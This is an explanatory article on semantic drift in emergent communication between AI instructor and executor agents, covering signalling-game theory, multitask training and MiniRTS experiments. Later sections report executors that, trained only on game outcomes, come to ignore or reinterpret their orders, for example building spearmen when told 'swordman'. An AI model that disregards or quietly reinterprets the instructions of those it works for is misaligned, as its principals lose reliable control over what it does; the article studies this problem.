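An agent whose behaviour is set by one number can't send the same message for every shape or press the same button for every message, though an agent with more freedom can. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction builds in the assumption that different signals should trigger different behaviour.

With two equally likely states, pooling is rarely a lasting problem. Jacob and colleagues note that almost every starting point leads to one of the two signalling systems, and in the simulations of *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, urn learning always approached one of these systems. With three states, a pair can get stuck using the same message for two of them. Suppose the game also has a circle, a green button and a third message, C. The instructor sends A for both triangles and squares, and sometimes B and sometimes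 C for circles. When the executor receives A, it presses red half the time and blue half the time, and when it receives B or C, it presses green. The pair gets every circle right and half of the triangles and squares, for a score of two thirds.

To do better, the pair would have to reserve one message, say C, for squares. If the instructor sends C for a square, the executor presses green and the pair always fails, whereas A would have worked half the time. If the executor presses blue on C, the pair also fails, because the instructor has sent C almost only for circles. Either agent loses points by moving towards the better code unless the other has already moved. In the two-state game, by contrast, an instructor that has been ignoring the shape can start to distinguish shapes without losing points, and it is then rewarded if the executor responds even slightly.

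Game theorists call the three-state trap *partial pooling*. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, found that states of partial communication may evolve with positive probability under standard evolutionary dynamics. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (2013) describes the same result for the *replicator dynamics*, a model in which strategies that do better than average become more common. A non-negligible share of starting points leads to these inferior codes, whereas the two-number game gets stuck only from exactly balanced starts. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, compare partial and full communication in finite and infinite populations, with and without mutation. The instructor loses nothing by switching between B and C for circles, so random changes may lead it to use B alone, which leaves C free and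 offers a way out of the trap.

Unequal probabilities can bring complete pooling back even with two states. If triangles come up 90% of the time, a pair that ignores the messages and always presses red scores 0.9. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms considers a population of such players and introduces a few newcomers who respond to the signals. Because the natives' signals carry no information about the state, the newcomers average only 0.5 against them. The newcomers can survive when the states are equally likely, because the natives also score 0.5, but they die out when the natives score 0.9. Evolution still sometimes reaches signalling systems, but the chance of ending in pooling rises with the disparity between the states' probabilities. The two-number model can't show this effect, because its expected reward is the same for either shape and the frequencies drop out.

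Partial pooling is a separate reason a reader may misinterpret the messages. One order may come to cover two situations that English distinguishes, and the executor will guess between them.

### Every perfect code is stable

Once a pair has reached a perfect code, will further training keep it there? Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026), in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, prove a result that bears on this. They study a wider class of games than Lewis did, in which the two players may have different payoffs and signals may have costs of their own. An equilibrium in their sense is *strict* if each player would lose by changing any of its choices while the other player stays put. It is *variationally stable* if, from any nearby point, the direction of improvement leads on balance back towards it. In symbols, if $q^*$ is the equilibrium, $q$ is a nearby pair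 of policies and $g(q)$ lists how much each possible change would raise the payoffs at $q$, then

$$\langle g(q),\, q - q^* \rangle < 0$$

where the brackets multiply matching entries and add them up. Sahitaj and colleagues show that, as long as every signal is in use, an equilibrium is variationally stable exactly when it is strict. Two standard learning methods, online mirror descent and regularised dual averaging, then converge to any such equilibrium if they start close enough.

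In the game with $K$ states, all $K!$ perfect codes are strict, since a wrong signal or a wrong button loses the point for that state. Pairs that start near one of these codes therefore move toward it. An English-speaking pair that makes small errors will return to English, and a pair using the swapped code will likewise return to that code. No single partial-pooling code is strict, because the choice between B and C for circles makes no difference to the reward, but a pair can still get stuck within the family of such codes.

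Sahitaj and colleagues also give a formula for the size of the stable neighbourhood. In the two-button game, this neighbourhood contains only points where the shortfalls of $\theta_I$ and $\theta_E$ from 1 add up to less than 1/32, but the exact solution shows that the gradient flow returns to English whenever they add up to less than 1. The theorem covers many games, and its estimate for this one is extremely conservative.

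Sahitaj and colleagues ran four learning algorithms, 50 times each from random starting points, on a family of games with two types of sender. These games had two strict equilibria, one of which was the other with the signals relabelled. All four algorithms reliably reached one of the two. Which one depended on the starting point and not on the algorithm, so switching to a different optimiser is unlikely to determine what messages mean.

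Changing the payoffs could settle what messages mean. In what Sahitaj and colleagues call honest-signalling games, every type of sender has a designated signal that it prefers to send, whatever the receiver does. In their example, the sender earns 1.5 for using the designated signal and another 1 if the receiver then chooses the right action. Such a game has only one equilibrium, in which the signals keep their designated meanings. With suitable learning algorithms, the players' behaviour, averaged over time, converges to this equilibrium from any starting point.

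The size of the bonus matters, as a variation on their example shows. If the bonus is 0.5, a sender using the designated code earns 1.5 in total and a sender using the swapped code earns 1. But a sender in a swapped pair that switches to the designated signal on its own earns only 0.5, because the receiver now presses the wrong button. The swapped code is therefore still a strict equilibrium, even though the designated code earns more. To remove it, the bonus has to exceed what the sender gains by being understood. With a plain shared reward, messages earn nothing by themselves, so the bonus is zero.

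### Who adapts to whom

Gradient methods are only one way to learn a code. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, look for algorithms that provably do well. In an *assistance game*, a human knows the goal, an assistant sees only the human's actions, and both receive the same reward. If the human's actions affect the reward only by informing the assistant, the game is a signalling game.

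The human and the assistant must learn together without a common controller. If both keep changing, each is learning from a partner whose behavior has already changed. To address this, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have the human's algorithm work out a good plan for both players, carry out the human half, and revise the plan only on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ times in $T$ rounds. The assistant, which does not know the plan, runs a separate trial-and-error learner for each human action, and each learner can adjust quickly when the best response changes. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the pair's total loss is at most the sum of two main parts: the loss that a single controller running both players would suffer, and the assistant's added loss while it catches up after each revision.

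This fits the calculation with unequal learning speeds, in which the slower learner had more influence over the code. In their algorithm the sender learns more slowly, but if the executor has learned English from people, it is safer for the executor to learn slowly and the instructor to adapt to it.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues guarantee that the average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are equal, which is widely believed to be false.

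The proof relies on a shortage of signals. Suppose the human has only ten signals, there are hundreds of possible states, and each assistant action is right for some of them. The assistant can then use at most ten different actions, one per signal, and the best code uses the ten that together cover the most states. Finding them is the maximum coverage problem, for which guaranteeing more than 63% of the optimum is known to be hard. This limit applies when the agents must decide which states share a signal, so it doesn't affect the game with $K$ signals for $K$ states, where a perfect code is easy to write down.

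Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also assume that the sequence of states is fixed in advance. With only three states and two signals, an adversary that chose each state after seeing the earlier rounds could keep the pair's average score at least a sixth of a point per round below that of the best fixed code. The players randomize independently, so there is always some state that they get right at most half the time.

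If the human and the assistant share a codebook before play starts, in which certain sequences of human actions signal a new policy for the assistant, the pair's loss grows more slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ instead of $T^{3/4}$. Such a codebook amounts to the prior agreement that Lewis wanted to do without. With or without a codebook, the guarantee covers only reward, so a pair that meets it may be using any code that earns enough.

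### Ten pairs and ten codes

If the starting point decides the code, pairs that train separately should end up with different codes and fail to understand each other. A *cross-pairing test* checks this by pairing a receiver with a sender it didn't train with. Wu and Xiao (2026) ran one on small neural networks in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*. They mainly study whether agents come to communicate about themselves, but their task also suits the question here.

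Each of two agents has a private state with three possible values and sees it only at the first of ten steps. At every step, each agent must choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. Each can also send one token per step, either one of six content tokens or a seventh that stands for silence. The tokens have no meaning at the start, and the reward depends on the actions, with a small penalty for speaking.

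Wu and Xiao trained ten pairs of agents from scratch with different random seeds. Communication within each pair raised the accuracy of actions that depend on the partner's state from 33%, the same as guessing, to 91%. Yet no two pairs learned the same mapping from tokens to states. This is unsurprising, since there are 120 ways to map three states to six content tokens even if the mapping must be one-to-one, and ten pairs picking at random would more likely than not all differ.

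The test then paired senders from one run with receivers from another, in 90 combinations. When a receiver received the first token from its own partner, the probability it assigned to the correct state rose from 0.334 to 0.803. With senders from other runs, the average rise was 0.001. In 51 of the 90 combinations, the receiver did worse than it would have with no message, because it mapped a token to the wrong state.

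The average gain was almost exactly zero, as the counting argument predicts. If two pairs hold perfect codes for $K$ states that match only by chance, their codes agree on one state on average, whatever $K$ is. A sender from one pair and a receiver from the other then succeed $1/K$ of the time, the same as guessing. Some combinations in the experiment agreed on more states than that, and agents whose codes matched better at the first step tended to gain more over the whole episode (a correlation of 0.71).

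Wu and Xiao give no significance tests for the 90 combinations because the same trained agents appear in more than one of them. All ten pairs had the same architecture and the same very simple task, and none started with a human language. Agents that start with English would have more in common at first, and how much of that they keep depends on later training.

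## Why does training on several tasks keep meanings stable?

When two agents train only with each other, nothing outside the pair ties their words to English. Jacob and colleagues propose a version of *multitask training* in which each task has its own instructor and all the instructors share one executor. They prove that this eliminates drift in the two-button game if the agents start in a particular way.

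### Two tasks and one executor

In the original task, red is right for a triangle and blue for a square. Suppose we add a mirror task with the colours swapped. Instructor 1 plays only the original task, and instructor 2 plays only the mirror task. The executor works for both and sees only the message, so it can't tell which task it is playing.

Each agent again has one number. The executor's number, $\theta_E$, is still the probability that it presses the button named in the message. The instructors' numbers, $\theta_{I1}$ and $\theta_{I2}$, are the probabilities that they write "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. An English speaker would do this in the original task and the opposite in the mirror task. If all three agents speak English, then $\theta_{I1} = 1$, $\theta_{I2} = 0$ and $\theta_E = 1$. The expected reward, averaged over the two tasks and with the same extra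 factor of ½ as before, simplifies to

$$J = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\theta_{I1} - \theta_{I2})\big(\theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Its slopes give the gradient flow:

$$\frac{d\theta_{I1}}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2}\big), \qquad \frac{d\theta_{I2}}{dt} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2}\big), \qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\theta_{I1} - \theta_{I2}\big)$$

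Two new quantities make these equations simpler. Let $y = \theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is the executor's lean towards English, and let $x = \theta_{I1} - \theta_{I2}$. Because English requires a high $\theta_{I1}$ and a low $\theta_{I2}$, $x$ measures how far the two instructors, taken together, lean towards English. Then

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{x}{2}$$

### Proposition 2

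In Proposition 2, Jacob and colleagues state that the gradient flow never leads to semantic drift if the executor starts with $\theta_E > \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the instructors start with equal values.

The proof follows $x$ and $y$ from the start, when $x$ is zero and $y$ is positive. The positive $y$ makes $x$ rise, and once $x$ is positive, $y$ rises too. Each then makes the other grow, so neither can decrease. Even if $\theta_{I1}$ stops at its limit of 1 or $\theta_{I2}$ stops at its limit of 0, $x$ is still positive, so $\theta_E$ keeps rising until it reaches 1. The instructors then finish learning English from an executor that always follows it.

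Until one of the numbers reaches its limit, the exact solution is

$$\theta_E(t) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\theta_E(0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big(e^{t/\sqrt{2}} + e^{-t/\sqrt{2}}\big)$$

The executor would end up following English however often the instructors wrote "push red" for a triangle at the start, whether always, never or half the time.

Training on several tasks keeps meanings stable because the instructors' errors cancel. Suppose both instructors write "push red" for a triangle 20% of the time. In the original task, this habit gives instructions that are wrong in ordinary English 80% of the time, so practice with instructor 1 teaches the executor to read the words backwards. In the mirror task, the same habit gives correct instructions 80% of the time, so practice with instructor 2 teaches the executor, just as strongly, to read them correctly. The executor's initial tendency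 therefore decides the outcome.

The previous section followed a pair that started with $\theta_E = 0.7$ and $\theta_I = 0.2$ and drifted all the way to the swapped code. With the mirror task added and both instructors starting at 0.2, the same executor behaves quite differently:

| Time | Instructor 1 follows English ($\theta_{I1}$) | Instructor 2 follows English ($1-\theta_{I2}$) | Executor follows English ($\theta_E$) | Average reward |
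|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 1.6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 2.4 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 3.2 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 4.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(A perfect code again scores 1 in the reward column.) The executor keeps all of its English, and instructor 1, which prevailed when it was the only partner, eventually adopts the executor's interpretation.

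The cancellation removes good influence along with bad. An executor that starts at 0.4 and trains with one instructor at 0.9 learns English, because the two numbers sum to more than 1. If it trains with two instructors that each start at 0.9, it drifts, because nothing offsets its own slight initial bias away from English. Proposition 2 therefore makes it more important for the executor to learn from people first.

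### When the instructors start apart

Jacob and colleagues prove the result only for instructors with equal starting numbers, but the equations for $x$ and $y$ also cover unequal ones. Solving them for any start gives

$$y(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(y_0 + \frac{x_0}{\sqrt{2}}\Big)e^{t/\sqrt{2}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(y_0 - \frac{x_0}{\sqrt{2}}\Big)e^{-t/\sqrt{2}}$$

The growing term decides the outcome, so an executor that starts above ½ drifts whenever

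$$\theta_{I2} - \theta_{I1} > \sqrt{2}\,\big(\theta_E - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

The limits at 0 and 1 don't affect this condition, since no number can reach a limit before $x$ or $y$ changes sign. The condition leaves some slack, so an executor that starts at 0.7 can tolerate a gap of up to 0.28 in the wrong direction, and any gap in the other direction helps.

If the executor starts at 0.7, instructor 1 at 0.2 and instructor 2 at 0.8, the gap between the instructors is 0.6, more than twice what the executor can tolerate. The executor switches to the wrong reading at about $t = 0.72$, slightly sooner than with one task ($t = 0.80$), and all three agents end up with the swapped code, which earns a perfect score on both tasks. When instructor 1 sees a triangle, it writes "push blue" and the executor presses red, and when instructor 2 sees a triangle, it writes "push red" and the executor presses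 blue. Adding the mirror task keeps the two codes symmetric and changes only which starting points lead to each. The swapped code's perfect score is consistent with Sullivan and Koller's later proof that, for language models, drift has no upper bound under training on outcomes alone.

In this example, both instructors follow English only 20% of the time, and their errors add up instead of cancelling. Whether errors cancel depends on the kind of mistake the instructors make. If an instructor understands English but doesn't yet know the rules of its task, copies of it placed in each task will write the same thing for a triangle, which gives the equal start of Proposition 2. An instructor that knows what to do in each task but thinks "red" means blue will write the wrong word in both tasks, and training on the mirror task won't correct it. So the shared start is quite a natural assumption if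 the instructors use words correctly but have poor strategies. It also matches the MiniRTS experiment of Jacob and colleagues, where every version of the game begins with a copy of the same instructor.

Without a shared start, adding tasks does little by itself to prevent drift. With one task, a quarter of pairs drifted under the random starts assumed in the previous section. With two tasks and two instructors that start independently, 23% drift, and with a very large number of mirrored tasks about 22% still do. The instructors' errors average out as their number grows, but each instructor then practises in a smaller share of the rounds and so learns English from the executor more slowly. The executor practises in every round, so it is easier to pull away from English. Slowing the executor's learning to match would reduce the share of pairs that drift to 17% with two tasks and towards zero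 with many.

### Other assumptions behind the proof

The tasks must also conflict. If both instructors play the original task and start at 0.2, they make the same errors with the same effect on the executor, which drifts even more readily than it would with one instructor.

The mirror task also has to make up enough of the practice. If both instructors start at 0.2 and the executor at 0.7, the executor keeps its English as long as the original task makes up at most about 77% of the rounds. Beyond that, instructor 1's errors outweigh instructor 2's. Real tasks rarely reverse each other exactly, so their errors would at best partly cancel.

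The game also assumes that the executor can't tell the tasks apart, so it has to use one reading of each message for both. But the executor in a latent language policy also sees the situation. If it could recognise the task from what it sees, it could learn a separate code for each one, and the game would split into two single-task games. With both instructors at 0.2 and the executor at 0.7, meanings would then drift in the original task but not in the mirror task.

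Finally, each agent in the proof has one number, and there are only two signals. Such an executor can't understand "push red" and misunderstand "push blue", whereas a real executor may know some words well and others badly. If the cancellation worked word by word, multitask training would preserve the words the executor already understood and do nothing for the rest. The proof also doesn't cover pooling. Jacob and colleagues left the extension to richer agents and larger vocabularies for future work, and nobody appears to have published such a proof since.

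### The comparison with human languages

Jacob and colleagues arrived at multitask training by thinking about human languages. They observe that the meanings of human words are remarkably stable even though the tasks people use them for change quickly. Words also tend to survive better when people use them often and when the language has many speakers. They reasoned that a population of instructors with varied needs, who use different parts of the vocabulary, might similarly stabilize the language of artificial agents.

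There is fairly strong evidence, at least for Indo-European languages, that frequently used words are replaced more slowly. Nearly all of these languages use related words for "two", but English *tail*, German *Schwanz* and French *queue* are unrelated. Across 200 basic meanings in 87 languages, frequency of use accounts for about half of the variation in how fast words have been replaced. Rácz, Passmore and colleagues (2019), in *Usage frequency and lexical class determine the evolution of kinship terms*, found an even stronger link for ten kinds of kinship term in 47 Indo-European languages. Herce and Loporcaro (2026), in *Adapting the AIS for geographic and phylogenetic research on language change dynamics*, used a 1920s survey of dialects in Italy and Switzerland that covered 349 concepts and about 400 places. Every dialect has a word for "ten" from the same root, while the words for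 "snot" go back to 93 different roots. The more common the concept, the fewer replacements they found (a rank correlation of −0.32).

Frequency's causal role is less certain. Wilson, Pappas and Mooers, in *The role of frequency of use in lexical change*, followed over a thousand words from Latin to Spanish and a similar number from Classical to Modern Greek. They found only a weak link between frequency and change, which rarely used borrowed words accounted for, and they doubt that frequency is a general mechanism. *Semantic Factors Predict the Rate of Lexical Replacement of Content Words* reports that a word's number of synonyms, its number of senses and how easily people can picture its meaning also help to predict replacement.

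The evidence about population size is weaker. *Rate of language evolution is affected by population size* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2015) compared ten pairs of closely related Polynesian languages from small islands and found that smaller populations lost words faster, while larger ones gained new words faster. *Population Size and the Rate of Language Evolution* (Greenhill, Hua and colleagues, 2018), by several of the same researchers, repeated the test on 153 pairs from three language families. Smaller languages lost words significantly faster only among the 14 Indo-European pairs. The 81 Austronesian pairs (the family that includes Polynesian) and the 58 Bantu pairs showed no significant pattern. The 2018 paper concludes that the effect is either not universal or weak enough for other influences to swamp it. One such influence may be isolation, which had the largest effect on vocabulary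 turnover among the five social and geographical factors tested in *Geographical and social isolation drive the evolution of Austronesian languages*.

Most of this research also measures how often a language replaces its word for a given meaning, rather than semantic drift. An executor that produces swordsmen on "create spearman" has kept the word and changed what it does. *Communicative need modulates competition in language change* (Karjus, Blythe and colleagues, 2020), which Jacob and colleagues cite for the stability of word meanings, instead examines when a new word drives out its near-synonyms. *Airplane* replaced *aeroplane*, for instance, but *famed* and *famous* grew more common together. In five collections of texts, a new word was more likely to displace its near-synonyms if the topic's importance was constant than if it was growing. That supports the idea that what people need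 to talk about shapes their vocabulary, but it doesn't show that varied needs keep meanings stable.

A closer parallel is the "law of conformity" that Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) proposed in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, which states that frequent words change meaning more slowly. They measured meaning with *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program computes from the words that appear near each word in a body of text. Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman then tried similar measurements on shuffled texts, in which no meaning could have changed. According to the *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018), much of the apparent law came from the method, because the embeddings of rare words are noisier and so seem to change more. In the master's thesis *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) reduced the noise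 by averaging over many training runs and still found that frequent words changed more slowly. The law probably holds, but with a smaller effect than first measured.

Even if all these patterns were well established, they would not explain Proposition 2. Each agent in the proof has a single number, so both messages keep or lose their meaning together and frequency cannot matter. The case of two instructors with the same task also shows that the number of instructors does not protect the executor by itself. The human evidence is better read as a reason to try several partners and varied tasks than as an explanation of why they work.

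An experiment with neural networks that start from human words allows a more direct comparison. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, first trained agents on English colour names that people had used to pick out one colour patch from three. A speaker and a listener then played the same game for reward. In some runs, the speaker played with 5 or 30 listeners in turn, and in some, Zhang and colleagues had duplicated the examples of rare colour names in the human data until each name appeared at least 100 or 200 times. They measured drift as the distance in colour space between the agents' typical example of each word and the human one. It stood at 10 to 12 before the agents played for reward, and afterwards, averaged over ten runs of each condition, it was as follows:

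| Listeners | Rare names left as they were | At least 100 examples of each | At least 200 examples of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.7 | 35.1 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 42.0 | 37.4 | 28.5 |
| 30 | 49.2 | 37.7 | 27.7 |

More exposure to rare words during the human-data stage reduced drift throughout, which fits the idea that well-learned words are harder to shift. More listeners didn't reduce drift, and without the extra examples they increased it. Colour categories became more compact with more listeners, as human ones are, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that group play favours conventions that are consistent but not necessarily human. The design differs from multitask training because one speaker has many listeners and not the reverse. The amount of play was also fixed, so each of 30 listeners practised for only one pass through the data. But all the listeners played the same game, and in the two-button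 equations, too, extra partners with the same task don't protect the executor's English.

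## Does multitask training still reduce drift in a complex strategy game?

Proposition 2 covers only agents with one adjustable parameter each, so it guarantees nothing about the neural networks that Jacob and colleagues used when they tried the same arrangement on MiniRTS. An instructor had about 2.8 million parameters and an executor about 2.4 million.

Training began with behaviour cloning on the recorded human games, which gave the orders their English meanings. Jacob and colleagues then fine-tuned the agents with PPO, using only the game's result as the reward (1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw). The opponents were scripted bots that each built a fixed number of one kind of unit (swordsmen, spearmen, cavalry, archers or dragons) and attacked as soon as the units were ready.

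### Changing which unit beats which

MiniRTS settles fights partly through a table of attack multipliers. Under the original rules, a swordsman's attack counts 1.5 times against a spearman, half against cavalry and nothing against a dragon. To make new tasks, Jacob and colleagues changed this table and left the rest of the game alone. They made eight variants, labelled B to J without an I, and in all of them the same five rows of numbers reappear under different unit names. In variant B, for example, swordsmen fight with the multipliers that dragons had originally, and spearmen with those of the cavalry. The unit with the biggest bonus against each opponent changes accordingly:

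| Opponent's army | Original rules | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swordsmen | Cavalry | Spearmen | Cavalry |
| Spearmen | Swordsmen | Dragons | Spearmen |
| Cavalry | Spearmen | Cavalry | Swordsmen |
| Dragons | Archers | Archers | Dragons |

No unit has a bonus against archers. An instructor facing cavalry should ask for spearmen under the original rules, more cavalry in variant B and swordsmen in variant C. This is a looser version of the mirror task in the button game, since some answers stay the same across variants. The executor receives the map, units and resources but not the multipliers, so it can hardly interpret "build spearman" differently in each variant.

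For multitask training, each variant got its own copy of the cloned instructor, and all the copies shared one executor. The agents played a batch of games under one set of rules, then the algorithm updated the executor and that variant's instructor. One multitask agent trained on the original rules and variants B and C, and another on variants G, H and J. For comparison, Jacob and colleagues trained single-task agents, each on one set of rules with one instructor and one executor.

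### Who wins more games

A single-task agent played 15,000 training games. A multitask agent played 15,000 under each of its three sets of rules, so its executor trained on 45,000 in all. Jacob and colleagues also ran both kinds of training for three times as long. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 test games each agent won against the bots.

| Rules | Cloned only | Single-task, 15,000 games | Multitask, 45,000 in all | Single-task, 45,000 games | Multitask, 135,000 in all |
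|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.3 | 65.7 | 76.5 | 86.9 | 90.6 |
| G | 11.6 | 73.0 | 75.7 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| H | 26.2 | 82.2 | 79.4 | 91.4 | 83.5 |
| J | 14.6 | 87.2 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Reinforcement learning with only a win-or-loss signal more than doubled the cloned agent's win rate under the original rules. It improved the win rate far more under the variants, where the cloned agent was following human strategies for the original game.

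When Jacob and colleagues give both methods the same number of games per set of rules, multitask training wins everywhere except in variant H, but the multitask executor has played three times as many games in total. The third and fourth columns of win rates compare agents that played 45,000 games each. There the single-task agent does better under the original rules (86.9% to 76.5%), in H (91.4% to 79.4%) and narrowly in J, while multitask training is ahead only in G, by 1.6 points. If an agent only needs to play under one set of rules, it is better to use all of its training games on those rules.

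The comparison changes when agents are needed for all three tasks. With 45,000 training games in total, one multitask agent wins 82.1% of the time, while three single-task agents for G, H and J, trained on 15,000 games each, win 80.8% on average. With 135,000 games in total, this small advantage is gone, and the separate agents win 86.2% on average while the multitask agent wins 84.9%.

Differences of one or two percentage points could also be due to chance. With 2,000 test games, a win rate near 75% has a standard error of about one percentage point, not counting variation between training runs. Jacob and colleagues trained each agent with several random seeds but reported only one win rate per agent.

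*Less is more* (2023) offers some outside support for the claim about efficiency. It trained a robot executor jointly on lifting an apple and lifting a banana, within the computing budget of the apple task alone, and found that sharing the executor made learning more efficient. But those two tasks need nearly the same movements, while the MiniRTS variants partly contradict each other.

### Pairing executors with unfamiliar instructors

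Win rates within a trained pair can't reveal drift, so Jacob and colleagues also ran a cross-pairing test. They compared a single-task executor trained on the original rules with a multitask executor trained on the original rules and variants B and C. Both were paired with the same four unfamiliar instructors. One was the cloned instructor, which still uses words as the human players did. The other three had trained on variants D, E and F, which neither executor had played.

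| Instructor and rules | Single-task, 15,000 games | Multitask, 45,000 in all | Single-task, 45,000 games | Multitask, 135,000 in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned, original rules | 48.4 | 60.7 | 59.2 | 67.2 |
| Trained on D | 74.8 | 88.3 | 85.9 | 89.1 |
| Trained on E | 57.5 | 72.9 | 68.7 | 76.6 |
| Trained on F | 73.2 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 92.3 |

The multitask executor wins more with every instructor. The gap is 12 to 15 points when both executors have played the same number of games per set of rules. When both have played 45,000 games in total, it shrinks to between 1.5 and 4.2 points, so most of the advantage in the headline comparison came from extra practice. The smallest gap, 1.5 points with the cloned instructor, is within the noise of the test games.

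The row for the cloned instructor still deserves some weight. At equal total training, the single-task executor had played under the original rules three times as often as the multitask one. This extra practice helped it with its own partner, but it did no better than the multitask executor on those rules when the English-speaking cloned instructor gave the orders.

Variants D, E and F are harder to interpret. In variant D, cavalry and dragons have the same multipliers as in B, and in variant E, archers and dragons have the same multipliers as in C. Only the multitask executor had practised with these pairs, so it may have won more in D and E partly because it knew how to fight with those units.

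Longer single-task training also raised the win rate with every unfamiliar instructor, from 48.4% to 59.2% with the cloned one. If the executor had been steadily developing a private language, we would expect its win rate with these instructors to fall. It probably drifted a little but became much better at fighting.

None of these pairings seems to involve two agents with separate private codes. Even the worst cross-pairing in MiniRTS won 48.4% of its games, well above the 30.3% of the cloned instructor with the cloned executor. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), by contrast, agents that invented a code from nothing to guide a vehicle to its goal succeeded 98% of the time with the partner they had trained with and 14% with agents from other runs. The English that the MiniRTS agents all started with evidently survived quite a lot of joint training.

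### Can an executor pass the test by not listening?

An executor that ignored its orders and played well would also do well with unfamiliar instructors. Xu, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, found this in the same game, against stronger opponents. They first trained an executor on the human recordings, then trained it to win without giving it any orders. They then tested it under several commanders, including a model that had learned to give orders from the human data, much like the cloned instructor of Jacob and colleagues.

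| Orders | Executor after reinforcement learning (% won) | Cloned executor (% won) |
|---|---|---|
| The best unit for the situation | 89.3 | 78.7 |
| Random | 53.3 | 12.3 |
| From the model trained on human orders | 43.6 | 7.8 |
| The worst unit for the situation | 15.9 | 0.2 |

The cloned executor lost almost every game under the human-like commander because it followed poor orders. The other executor won far more often, mostly because it relied less on the orders. It won 57.5% of its games without any orders, so random ones had little effect on it. Xu and colleagues label it "command-ignorant", which is a little strong because the best and worst orders did affect it. But on their evidence, a high win rate with a cloned instructor can mean either that an executor understands English or that it has come to ignore its orders.

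Jacob and colleagues checked whether the multitask executor uses its instructor's orders. On variant D it won 88.3% of its games with the instructor for D, 41% with an instructor from another variant, and 33.2% with an instructor that gave random orders, so it was clearly using them. They don't report the same check for the single-task executor, so it's unclear whether it lost more games with unfamiliar instructors because it misread their orders or because it neglected them.

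The cloned instructor is also a weaker strategist than one trained to win. When it replaced each executor's training partner, the win rate fell from 65.7% to 48.4% for the single-task executor and from 76.5% to 60.7% for the multitask one. Those drops reflect both worse orders and misunderstood ones. Testing the executors with an instructor trained on the original rules alongside a frozen English-speaking executor would have separated the two effects, because that instructor could plan well without a private code.

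### What gets built on "build swordman"

A more direct test is to compare the words with the actions. Jacob and colleagues gave both executors randomly chosen orders and kept the cases in which the order was to create, build, train or make a named unit and the executor trained some unit. For each named unit, they calculated how often the executor produced each type of unit. If every word had kept its meaning, all the probability would lie on the diagonal of the resulting table, with "archer" always leading to archers, for example.

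The off-diagonal probabilities added up to 2.98 for the single-task executor and 1.98 for the multitask one. Each word's probabilities add up to 1, so if the table covers all seven kinds of unit, the single-task executor trained the wrong unit about 43% of the time on average and the multitask executor about 28%. If the table covers fewer kinds, both averages are higher. Multitask training reduced the mismatch by about a third, whereas in the button game it removed drift completely.

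Some of the remaining mismatch may not be drift. An executor can't train a dragon without the right building, and it may still be carrying out an earlier order when a random new one arrives. Both would put probability off the diagonal even for an executor that understood English perfectly. Jacob and colleagues don't report a total for the cloned executor, which would have shown how much of the mismatch existed before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues' cloned executor built the unit it was told to build in 84% to 96% of attempts, depending on the unit, but those attempts were easier because they came at the start of a game and allowed 30 steps.

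Testing with random orders does avoid a problem in a more recent experiment. Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, trained a strategist and an executor together in MicroRTS, a different game from MiniRTS. The strategist chose from 16 named commands, each with its own test of success. The executor earned extra reward for passing these tests, with more weight on commands it was failing. By the end of training, every command met its target success rate of 80% or came within five points of it.

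Leenders and colleagues then froze the executor and replayed games from the same random seed with one command changed. Ordering heavy units instead of light ones raised the share of heavy units among new troops from 0% to 100%. Ordering an attack instead of a defence didn't move the army further forward, and ordering workers to harass the enemy didn't send them forward either, although both commands had a 79% success rate in training. The strategist issued the attack command only when an army already existed, and by then the executor usually met the success criterion anyway. They conclude that a measure of obedience should compare what happens under different commands in the same state.

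Random orders come close to that, because they don't depend on the situation. But the message-action table covers only orders to train units, the kind that Leenders and colleagues found to work. It leaves out "attack", "retreat" and "defend", which are more open to reinterpretation. After Xu and colleagues improved their executor with reinforcement learning, its actions had moved furthest from human ones on orders to attack or defend, while it still responded to "mine" and "stop" as people did. They attributed the change to better tactics, but with an order as vague as "attack", it is hard to tell better tactics from a new meaning.

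### Why "swordman" in particular

"Swordman" (the game's spelling) drifted most, towards the meaning of "spearman". Jacob and colleagues suggest that spearmen are slightly stronger overall, so a player who misreads "swordman" as "spearman" does unexpectedly well, and the reward reinforces the mistake.

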